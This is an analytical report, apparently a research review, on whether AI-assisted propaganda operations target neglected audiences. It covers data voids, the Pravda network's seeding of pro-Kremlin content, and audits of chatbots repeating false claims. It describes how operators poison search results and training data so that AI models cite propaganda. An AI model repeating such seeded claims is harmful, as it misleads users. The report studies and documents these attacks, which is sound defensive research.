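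The researchers also explain why such gains might favour foreign operators. Fear of prosecution or of losing clients restrains an Indian consultant but has little effect on someone working from another country. They conclude that existing social defences do little to limit AI's efficiency gains. Their evidence on small languages is limited, though, because they generally interviewed people in English, in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, and did not measure how much propaganda appeared in any language.

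### What still protects small languages

Poor AI writing gives small languages some protection. Daepp and colleagues found AI weaker in many of India's smaller languages in 2024, though models have improved greatly since then. A harder problem for operators is that they can't judge the quality of text in a language they can't read. Musser's cost model assumed that a reviewer discards poor drafts. An operator targeting Quechua speakers would have to hire one as a reviewer, which brings back much of the cost that AI was supposed to remove, or publish the drafts unread and risk ridicule.

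Small audiences also weaken the case. In the worked example earlier, an AI desk facing thin scrutiny needed an audience of 625,000 if it reached 2% of people, and 6.25 million if it reached 0.2%. Latvia's 1.1 million Facebook users are enough at the higher rate but not at the lower one. Malta, with a little over half a million inhabitants, is too small at either rate. A sponsor could value a Latvian reader at far more than the $1 in the example, since Latvia borders Russia and belongs to NATO. But then the sponsor would be choosing Latvia for its position, and the shortage of Latvian-speaking moderators would only be a convenience.

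News also spreads differently in many of these languages. Radio is still a main source of news in much of rural Africa, and a website full of AI-written Swahili articles may never reach those listeners. People everywhere also pass on stories in private messages, which have no editor and which outsiders can rarely see. An operation that relied on them could succeed while leaving researchers little evidence.

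### Few attacks or few observers

Known operations in low-resource languages are rare, which could mean that operators seldom target these languages or that their operations go unnoticed. If outsiders found half of all operations in German but only a tenth of those in Latvian, five known German operations for every Latvian one would mean that operators had targeted both languages equally often.

People probably miss operations in small languages. Local researchers are the most likely to spot them, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Colonialism in Content Moderation Research* describes how scholars in Africa, Asia and Latin America struggle to improve automated detection in their own languages. Platform investigators may also not suspect a post until someone who knows the language has read it.

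AI developers depend less on local observers, because they can translate an operator's prompts from any language the model handles. Yet OpenAI's published cases about Africa, including the Godsin articles and "Stop News", mainly involve English and French. This is only moderate evidence that operators have not moved into African languages in large numbers, because they may be using open-weight models instead.

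Armenia offers a rough check. It has about three million people and a language that few outsiders read, but foreign researchers were watching its elections closely. They found CopyCop sites aimed at the country and traced the Russian infrastructure behind them. So operators do target small countries, and investigators can find them there. But Russia also badly wanted to influence an Armenian election, which would have been reason enough to target the country.

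## The case that search engines and chatbots are most exposed

Few people visited most of the fake websites described so far, but those who consider search engines and chatbots the most exposed think visitor counts are a poor measure of an operation's effect. An article that hardly anyone opens can still matter if a search engine ranks it on the first page or a chatbot repeats its claims to someone who has never heard of the site. This is most likely on subjects with little reliable text, because the software has few better sources to use.

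### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, point out that a search engine can only rank pages that exist. Changing the results for "basketball" requires outranking a vast number of pages, but for a rare search term a few new pages may reach the top. Users went past the first page of results in fewer than 3% of Bing searches.

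One example is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. Hardly anyone searched for it until November 2017, when a gunman attacked a Baptist church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman, to the far-left movement Antifa. They got the claim onto the first page of results and into the suggested searches. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut it off after "Murders", so a headline about a rumour appeared to confirm it.

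Some voids last much longer, and some involve no manipulator. Golebiewski and boyd note that image searches for "CEO" mostly returned white men, partly because stock-photo companies label their pictures that way. Bad results therefore don't prove that someone planned them.

A chatbot that searches the web has the same gaps. It turns the user's question into a search and writes an answer using text from some of the pages it finds. A reader can notice an unfamiliar name in a list of links, but a chatbot blends its sources into one fluent paragraph. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a mid-2024 test in which ten leading chatbots repeated stories from John Mark Dougan's network 32% of the time and cited his fake local news sites as reliable sources.

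### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to reach people through chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger group of sites it called Portal Kombat, and traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The network only reposts material from Russian state media such as RT and TASS, pro-Russian Telegram channels, and official websites. Software translates it, often badly. A Chinese-language article on the site aimed at Taiwan spelled BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

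NewsGuard counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, in dozens of languages, including Czech, Finnish and Irish. About 40 of them were in Russian and used the names of Ukrainian cities and regions.

The usual estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The project counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 distinct sites published in 48 hours and scaled up the result. The estimate is crude because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample, and it is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. NewsGuard and others later gave 3.6 million as the total for 2024, but the sample dates from January and February 2025.

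The same counts are evidence against the idea that the network concentrates on neglected places. In 48 hours, the site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles and the one aimed at Turkey published 387, while those aimed at South Sudan, Cameroon and Guinea-Bissau published 19, five and three. The operators put most of their output where there was already plenty to read, though a few articles may be enough to stand out where little else exists.

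Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The network's 67 Telegram channels had a median of eight followers. None of the sites has a search function, and scrolling sometimes fails.

### Deliberate seeding

The American Sunlight Project concluded that sites this unpleasant to use were probably not meant for people. It thinks their most likely audience is the software that collects web pages for search engines and for training large language models (LLMs), and it called the tactic "LLM grooming". It also noted that the network's operators had worked to raise the sites' search rankings.

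The project's argument from timing is weaker. It dates the Pravda sites to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard dates the network to April 2022, seven months before the release. The project also allowed for two other motives, which could coexist. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that people come across the articles or Wikipedia editors cite them, or they may hope that readers will believe a claim more readily after seeing it in several places. A contractor paid by volume might build much the same network with no interest in AI.

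Dougan gave the clearest statement of intent at a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, when he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But his own sites belong to CopyCop, so his remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, and is only indirect evidence of what the people who run Pravda intended.

NewsGuard then tested whether seeding worked by asking ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, about 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

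### Why leading questions produce higher figures

Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, obtained a figure that NewsGuard had left out of its report: neutral and leading questions produced a wrong answer in about 16% of cases. Deliberate requests for misinformation must therefore have succeeded between 53% and 69% of the time, depending on whether the 16% is a share of all 450 answers or only of the 300 answers to neutral and leading questions.

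Someone who asks a chatbot to write propaganda already knows what they want, so the chatbot's compliance is little evidence of whether it misleads ordinary users. A leading question is closer to normal use. NewsGuard asked, for example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he had not banned Donald Trump's social network. The question prompts the chatbot to give a reason, and it probably also steers the search towards pages that tell the false story, because those pages use the same words. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim.

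Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased questions and 24% to questions the study calls malicious. These figures include citations of official Russian sources and citations in answers that did not endorse the source. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network.

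### Information gaps

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that the chatbots' mistakes come from data voids rather than grooming. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned broad claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five copied obscure details from Pravda stories.

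Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to the narrow questions, which the researchers take as evidence of data voids. They argue that if seeding had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* covers questions about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The Ukrainian version is among the most thoroughly debunked stories of the war, and the two questions about it produced no Pravda citations. The two questions about Armenia produced 12. The allegation was nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how much other people had written about each country, although 12 citations, all from Copilot, are a small sample.

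The appendix also complicates NewsGuard's account. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and Grok the other six. Gemini gave two thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never cited Pravda. Gemini doesn't always show its sources, so Pravda may have influenced its answers without being cited, but the evidence can't show that the network caused most of the errors.

The chatbots handled Pravda badly even when they did not support its claims. Thirty such answers cited a Pravda site. Ten of them described the reports as conflicting, and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

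The 33% and 5% figures differ mostly because the methods differed. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers to that question cited Pravda. They counted only answers that confirmed a claim, while NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated it with a warning. They also ran their test weeks after NewsGuard published, when NewsGuard's debunking had already filled some of the gaps.

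The two explanations conflict less than their supporters' dispute suggests. The American Sunlight Project asked why someone built the Pravda network, while Alyukov and colleagues asked why chatbots cite it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda aims at data voids, because it translates everything, including stories that Western media already cover. But an operator who republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill some voids without aiming at them. The evidence that information gaps lead chatbots to cite Pravda is fairly good. The evidence about the operators' intentions is much thinner, and collecting more chatbot answers won't show what they intended.

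### Propaganda in training data

A chatbot can also learn propaganda during training. A developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches, but removing what a model has already learned is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 pages is a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion items in one monthly release, but it could be a large share of the material on an obscure subject.

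DFRLab could not test whether models had learned the Pravda pages, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. It tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening of an RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from a Doppelganger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab concluded that success varies greatly and often depends on chance. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) nevertheless reports removing the Pravda sites from the training data of a model for European languages.

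### Audits in 2026

Current models still fail when auditors ask about subjects with little reliable coverage. In the latest test, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures are high partly because GDI chose topics on which it had already found a data void, and because it counted contested claims, which are not always false. The two models scored almost the same, although models from Mistral and Anthropic were at opposite ends of the scale in the InfoOps Bench tests described earlier. A model's reluctance to write propaganda may therefore do little to stop it from repeating propaganda it finds in search results.

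The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos tested how the models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported or strengthened a claim, 31% used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% debunked them. A Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

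In a different kind of test, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions, and three supplied full summaries with links and quotations (Poukhli, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*). That is a serious problem for sanctions, but users who ask for RT by name know the source.

| Audit | Answers | What the auditors counted | Rate |
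|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | False claim repeated, even with a warning | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Russian state-linked source cited | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claim from one Russian front supported or strengthened | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Contested or false claim repeated, on topics with data voids | 70–71% |

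The rates don't form a trend, because each group asked different questions and counted different things. Nobody has asked older and newer models the same questions, which would show whether chatbots are improving.

### Does the language of the question matter?

Small languages should have more data voids, but the audits provide only weak evidence that chatbots are less reliable in them. Maristany de las Casas asked the same questions in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in nine of 60 each in German and French, a gap that could easily be chance. All of these languages have plenty of digital text, so the result is little evidence of how chatbots perform in Latvian or Quechua.

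His study does show how a chatbot carries an article across languages. ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing the same English-language RT article, which an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Those readers probably would not have found that site on their own. Chatbots could also help speakers of small languages by bringing them reliable reporting that exists only in English.

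The language of the question mattered more in *Friend or Foe* (2026), an audit of four open-weight models built on the same base but further trained for different language communities. The researchers asked them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted disinformation least when the question was in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. Ten narratives are too few to explain why. State-controlled media may have a broader effect through training data. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that models rate the governments of countries with tighter media control more favourably when asked in the national language.

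### How many people would ask

An audit estimates how likely a chatbot is to answer a given question badly, but not how often people ask that question. Alyukov and colleagues point out that to get a bad answer, a user has to ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail.

The number of people who get false answers from chatbots depends heavily on how many ask about topics where the Pravda network has filled a data void. ChatGPT had close to 45 million users in the EU in late 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 asked such a question each month and that ChatGPT supported the false claim one time in six. About 750 people a month would receive a false answer, fewer than the visits to the network's American site in December 2024. If one user in 100 asked such a question, the number would be 75,000, and the network would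 have a larger audience than most of the operations in OpenAI's takedown reports. Chatbot companies could work out the real share from their records, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

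## Whether operators choose neglected places or valuable audiences

The arguments about news deserts, foreign disputes, small languages and data voids all depend on the assumption that low scrutiny attracts operators. A rival explanation is that operators go where the political stakes are highest and use a local or regional name only as a disguise. On this view, someone who invents a newspaper for a small town in Pennsylvania wants to influence who wins Pennsylvania, and doesn't care whether the town has a real newspaper.

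Fake local news sites can target very well-informed audiences. *Digital Pink Slime* (Lepird, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, includes "EP Today" among its examples. The site was presented as Brussels-based, but Lepird attributes it to India and identifies its audience as the European Parliament, whose members have staff and advisers and are covered by a large press corps.

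The rival view is that operators choose valuable audiences and that weak scrutiny is only a convenience. The two explanations often predict the same choice, because a rural county in Wisconsin may be both short of reporters and politically valuable. But given a news desert in a state that one party always wins and a well-covered city in a closely contested state, an operator looking for weak scrutiny would prefer the news desert, and one looking for influence would prefer the city.

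### Fake local news sites and close elections

American fake local news sites are the best test, because researchers know the supposed locations of hundreds of them. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* found that 45% of the 1,265 sites NewsGuard counted in 2024, or about 570, targeted communities in swing states. The seven states that most commentators called swing states that year have about 18% of the US population. Axios did not say which states it counted, but even with Florida and Ohio, the share would be only about 29%. The sites were therefore at least one and a half times as common in swing states as they would be if they were spread in proportion to population.

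That leaves about 700 sites elsewhere. Illinois topped Axios' list of the most frequently targeted states, although it has not had a close presidential election for decades. This is probably because Brian Timpone, the founder of Metric Media, lives there, which has little to do with either explanation. NewsGuard's list also includes outlets that reject the label, such as States Newsroom, whose deputy director told Axios that NewsGuard's description of it was wrong. States Newsroom names every donor who has given more than $1,000.

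Advertising spending is a better guide to operators' priorities than the number of sites they run, because a site filled from templates costs almost nothing. In *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook*, Lepird, Ng and Carley (2025) collected 14,581 Facebook advertisements that three networks of such sites bought between 2018 and 2024. Spending rose from $1.1 million in 2020 to almost $8 million in 2024, but fell sharply in 2021, when there was no national election. Eight of the ten states with the most spending were among the closest in the 2020 presidential election, and the other two were Ohio and West Virginia.

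The researchers then compared spending in each state with eight characteristics, including its wealth, median age and rural share of the population. Only the margin between the candidates in 2020 had a statistically significant correlation with spending. That correlation was −0.52 in both 2022 and 2024, so the networks tended to spend more in closer states. For the rural share, it was only −0.09 in 2022 and −0.04 in 2024.

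This is fairly strong evidence that American networks pay to reach valuable voters, but it has three weaknesses as a test of neglect.

- A state is too large a unit. Wisconsin contains both cities with several newsrooms and counties with very few reporters, and the networks could have shown their Wisconsin advertisements mainly in the latter. A state's rural share is also only a rough stand-in for its lack of local news.
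- The significance levels imply that the calculations covered about 29 states in 2022 and 26 in 2024, presumably the ones where the networks advertised. States where they spent nothing would also be informative.
- One network, Courier, accounted for 87% of the spending in 2024. Axios describes Courier as much more open about its funding and motives than Metric Media, so it may not count as an influence operation at all.

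Metric Media was less selective with its free posts than with its advertising. The network posted news about every state on its Facebook pages, including places of no electoral interest. It made 392,849 such posts in 2020 and only 4,735 in the first eight months of 2024, while its advertising spending rose from about $209,000 to $977,000 over the same two election years. This fits the earlier argument that cheap text leads operators to add small audiences without abandoning valuable ones.

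The advertisements often had little local content. In 2022 the networks ran the same housing advertisement in several states, changing only the name of the state and the rent increase (30% in North Carolina, 17% in Wisconsin). The Facebook groups that shared links to the sites included "Republicans of the Palm Beaches" and "Philadelphia 8th Ward GOP". Members of such groups follow politics closely and are unlikely to lack political news.

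Lepird's thesis describes the sites as posing as outlets of small communities, particularly in swing states and places of national electoral importance. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, since operators may choose a state for its close election and name the site after a small community there.

### Storm-1516 and the 2026 midterms

Foreign operators paid close attention to the US elections of 3 November 2026. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), Storm-1516 made false claims about three Democratic Senate candidates. It had previously attacked Kamala Harris, the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar and Germany's Greens. All are prominent targets in elections that attract heavy press coverage.

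One of the three was James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, a video appeared that falsely accused him of assaulting a pupil. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that researchers linked the AI-generated videos about him to Storm-1516, and that the real former student denied the allegations. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two of the candidates. Using a real person makes a story more convincing, but it also lets reporters check the story with that person.

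Other Russian material had even less to do with neglected places. Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the congressional intelligence committees, described a Russian campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Both are Democrats with a stake in the matter, but independent researchers also saw a Russian effort. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes fake posts that impersonated real news outlets, and NewsGuard has reported a steep rise in the impersonation of trusted national media. Imitating a national broadcaster gives an operator a name that readers know, but the broadcaster has the staff and audience to expose the fake.

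Himes thought the operators were not being selective. "They're throwing everything out there to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy," he told reporters. If he is right, the midterm material is evidence that Russia considered American voters valuable, but it shows little about how Russia chose among them.

The Talarico video also suggests that scrutiny can be thin for a short time even in a closely watched contest. Google and Microsoft AI products repeated its false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On the day someone invents an accusation, there may be little reliable text about it, however famous the person accused. The same kind of data void formed around Sutherland Springs. Texans were already voting, so any delay in correcting the story could have lost Talarico votes. But an operator who cared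 only about influence would also have released the video during voting, so the timing doesn't show that the operators were looking for a gap in scrutiny.

### Data centres, tariffs and a fake think tank

Two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 tried to join debates that were already active. In "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posing as Americans posted comments and pictures on X that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the prices a grid operator pays for generating capacity, based on a genuine regional newspaper's reporting, and posted them beside links to real news stories.

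These operators used the work of real reporters and added their own comments to a platform full of other people's opinions, which is close to the opposite of filling a news desert. Data centres are a local issue in many places, and operators looking for neglected places could have invented newspapers for towns where companies planned to build them. The operators also addressed Chinese people overseas. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, they urged a former Chinese police officer living there to expose the country's "dark side".

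"Tech and Tariffs" criticised US trade and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that depicted President Trump but never China or Xi Jinping, and one of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. They worked in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, none of which is a low-resource language. A connected network of accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, in posts that OpenAI's models had not written. OpenAI found no evidence that the material in either operation spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

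The "International Burke Institute" mainly targeted readers in Western countries. Besides promoting the institute, one of the Russian operators wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another operator made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' posts.

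The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its reports portrayed France, Germany and the EU as having lost their independence. One report called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light instead of the German "Ampelkoalition". OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the text from a Slavic language. Any German editor would have noticed the mistake, but the operators published on their own website and needed no editor's approval.

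### Nine operations in OpenAI's 2026 reports

OpenAI described nine covert influence operations in its reports of February, June, August and October 2026. The table leaves out ordinary scams and a Chinese attempt to approach American officials through a fake consulting firm, which looked more like spying than persuasion.

The last column depends on two rules. An audience has thin scrutiny if few reporters, fact-checkers or moderators serve the people the operation targets, or if those people know too little about the subject to spot a false claim. A venue has thin scrutiny if an outside outlet published the operation's material with little sign of checking it, or if the operators used their own website or Telegram, which moderates lightly. Operators' ordinary accounts on X, YouTube and similar platforms do not count, because moderators there regularly remove them.

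| Operation | Audience | Venue | Language | Topic | Where scrutiny was thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone" (February) | Argentinians | Regional news sites, Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Spanish | Arrest of Konstantin Rudnev | Venue only |
| "No Bell" (February) | Readers in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Angola and elsewhere in Africa | African news sites, Facebook pages | Mainly English | Praise for Russia, criticism of Ukraine, Britain and the US | Venue and part of the audience |
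| "Fish Food" (February) | Followers of pro-Russian accounts in several countries | Telegram, X, website of the Rybar network | Russian, English, Spanish | Praise for Russia, criticism of Ukraine and the West | Venue only |
| "Cyber special operations" (February) | Japanese public, Chinese dissidents and their followers | X, YouTube, Blogspot, Pixiv | Japanese, English, Chinese | Japan's prime minister, critics of the Chinese Communist Party | Neither |
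| "Data Center Bandwagon" (June) | Americans, Chinese people overseas | Mainly X | English, Chinese | Data centres and electricity bills, dissidents | Neither |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (June) | International, including Taiwan | X | English, Italian, Japanese, Chinese | US tariffs and technology policy | Neither |
| "International Burke Institute" (August) | Readers in the US, Germany, France, Poland and Turkey | Own website, Telegram, other social media | Mainly English, some German | National sovereignty, criticism of the West | Venue only |
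| "Dark Clark" (October) | People in Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru | Fake research centre, social media, emails to schools | Probably Spanish | Ukraine's reputation, local politics | Venue and part of the audience |
| "Bogus Bylines" (October) | Readers of international news, Persian speakers | Small and medium-sized news outlets, social media | English, Persian | War between the US and Iran | Venue only |

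Two of the nine operations had an audience with little scrutiny, and only in part. Some of the "No Bell" pages were about countries such as Angola, which have fewer fact-checkers than South Africa. "Dark Clark" counts mainly because of the Lima schools, whose staff probably knew little about Stepan Bandera. Four other operations had little scrutiny only at the venue, and for the remaining three this was true of neither the audience nor the venue.

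Someone else could reasonably classify several of these cases differently. "Fish Food" counts only because of Telegram, and its operators were serving an audience they already had. Rybar, the pro-Russian network behind it, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main channel. If the venue rule covered only outside outlets that accepted an operation's text, it would apply to three operations ("Trolling Stone", "No Bell" and "Bogus Bylines"). Under any reasonable rule, low scrutiny is much more common in the venues than in the audiences.

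The three operations with thin scrutiny in neither place attracted almost no interest. The videos that OpenAI found attacking Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, had at most four views each. All three operations were Chinese and none of the other six was, so the difference in results could come from how Chinese operators work as easily as from the level of scrutiny. Breakout Scale ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they are higher for planted articles regardless of how many people read them.

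Antoniuk reports that OpenAI thought the methods in the two October operations closely resembled those of complex campaigns from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. This is mild evidence against the idea that easily produced text has led operators to target new places.

### What takedown reports miss

Even if the nine cases were a random sample of all influence operations, two in nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 60%. They are not random, and most of the distortions in the sample probably make neglected audiences look rarer than they are.

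A company sees only what passes through its own service. In mid-October 2025, the Chinese law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts. If the user had edited the report in a word processor, this operation would probably be missing from the table.

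The same user's status reports mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, which leave no record with OpenAI. OpenAI said it could not tell why the June operators had used an American model to criticise American AI. If operators choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to their audience, the missing records merely shrink the sample, but they would distort the comparison if, for example, small contractors working in poor countries used free models more often than state agencies did.

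Investigators also find more operations in places where they have staff and know the languages. OpenAI often establishes where an operation published by searching the internet for text that matches what ChatGPT wrote. This works well for an English article on a Ghanaian news site but poorly for a message in a private group or a script read on local radio.

Public interest affects which operations get reported. A false video about a Senate candidate in Texas drew attention from the Associated Press, NPR and several groups of researchers within days, while a similar video about a county commissioner might draw none. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Two operations in OpenAI's June report achieved almost nothing, and were probably included partly because they targeted AI infrastructure and OpenAI itself. Without them, the table would have two fewer operations outside low-scrutiny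 environments.

Unequal detection can reverse the apparent ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 operations and most of them target neglected audiences.

| | Closely watched audiences | Neglected audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that exist | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that investigators find each one | 50% | 10% |
| Operations in published reports | 20 | 6 |

Someone reading the published reports would conclude that 77% of operations targeted closely watched audiences, when the true figure was 40%. The ranking reverses when the ratio between the two chances of detection is larger than the ratio between the two published totals. OpenAI's table lists seven operations that targeted closely watched audiences and two that targeted partly neglected ones, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Nobody has measured how much more likely operations aimed at closely watched audiences are to be detected,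 but if they are more than 3.5 times as likely, most operations targeted neglected audiences.

This problem affects the evidence about venues less. Once OpenAI has an operator's drafts, it can find a published article on an obscure website almost as easily as on a famous one, provided that search engines index both. The Facebook advertising figures are also more robust, because Meta's public library of political advertisements covers every state. But those figures describe American political networks, and foreign operators may behave differently.

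### Evidence that could settle the question

Planning documents would be the most direct evidence, especially if they listed the places operators rejected and why. The closest public examples are the commercial proposals a ChatGPT user drew up for Rybar. They offered clients social media accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa in two languages, paid articles in French-language media and a team to interfere in an election. The user asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, discussed a campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and considered inflaming protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

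Elections and unrest seem to have determined which countries appeared in these proposals, which supports the view that operators choose valuable audiences. Scrutiny may still have mattered once the countries were chosen, because paid articles bypass editors. But the proposals are sales pitches, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried them out. A pitch is likely to stress what the client would gain, even if the seller privately prefers countries where the work is easy.

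The June report contains a different kind of planning document, a work report on using Facebook. The Chinese operators who wrote it wanted to reach more people in the regions they were targeting and to keep their accounts from being shut down. They treated moderation on Facebook as an obstacle to work around, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any plan to move somewhere with less of it. By contrast, the operators of "Nine-emdash Line", another Chinese operation, had asked ChatGPT for niche blogs and less regulated forums.

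OpenAI may already hold better evidence about how operators choose venues. If the pitches that the "Bogus Bylines" operators drafted name the outlets, OpenAI could compare the outlets that received a pitch with those that published. This could show whether the operators tried large newspapers first and ended up in small ones, or approached only small ones.

To compare audiences, researchers would need to search equally hard everywhere. They could choose languages at random, give each the same number of hours and fluent investigators, and have two teams search each language without sharing results. They could then use the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many operations both missed. If one team found 12 operations, the other found 10, and four appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30, of which the teams together had found 18. Ecologists use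 the same method to count animals. The estimate would be too low if some operations, such as those in private messages, were hard for any team to find.

Newspaper closures allow another test that doesn't depend on a leak. The closures of June 2026 deprived towns in southern Illinois of local news but didn't change their electoral value. Researchers could count the fake sites and ads aimed at those towns before and after the closures, and do the same for similar towns that kept their papers. An increase only in the towns that lost their papers would be good evidence that neglect itself attracts operators.

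## Whether thin coverage brings more readers and more belief

Even if researchers found more fake newspapers in the Illinois towns that lost real ones, the operators would still need residents to read and believe the articles. Two American studies have measured readership, and neither found that it was higher in news deserts.

### Who reads fake local news sites

In a Stanford University study released in 2023, Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke and colleagues analysed the web browsing of American adults in the months around the 2020 election. According to the Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?*, 3.7% of Americans visited a fake local news site in that period, while 36.4% visited a genuine local news site and 39.1% a known misinformation site. The heaviest reader of fake local news opened ten articles, probably in a single session. Nobody in the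 data read any of the automated material on things like petrol prices and professional licences, which made up more than half of what the sites published.

The sites also seem to have reached the wrong readers. Most of them pushed conservative causes, but people under 30 and supporters of Joe Biden visited more often than others. The study also counted the left-leaning Courier sites, which may explain part of this.

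The researchers found no relationship between living in a news desert and visiting these sites, but they could easily have missed one. Suppose a panel has 1,000 people and 2% of them, or 20 people, live in news deserts. At the average rate, 37 of the 1,000 would visit a fake local site, including, on average, fewer than one person from a news desert. If people in news deserts visited at three times the average rate, only about two of them would visit.

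Greene and colleagues had far more data, from millions of people who used Microsoft's Edge browser in August and September 2021 and had agreed to share their browsing activity. They calculated visits per million page requests for each county and compared news deserts with other counties in three ways: directly, after matching counties with similar populations, and after allowing for differences between states and days.

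Fake local news sites received almost no traffic anywhere. In all three comparisons, people in news deserts visited them slightly less than other people did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The margins of error are also consistent with people in news deserts visiting slightly more, by at most about one extra visit in every three million page requests.

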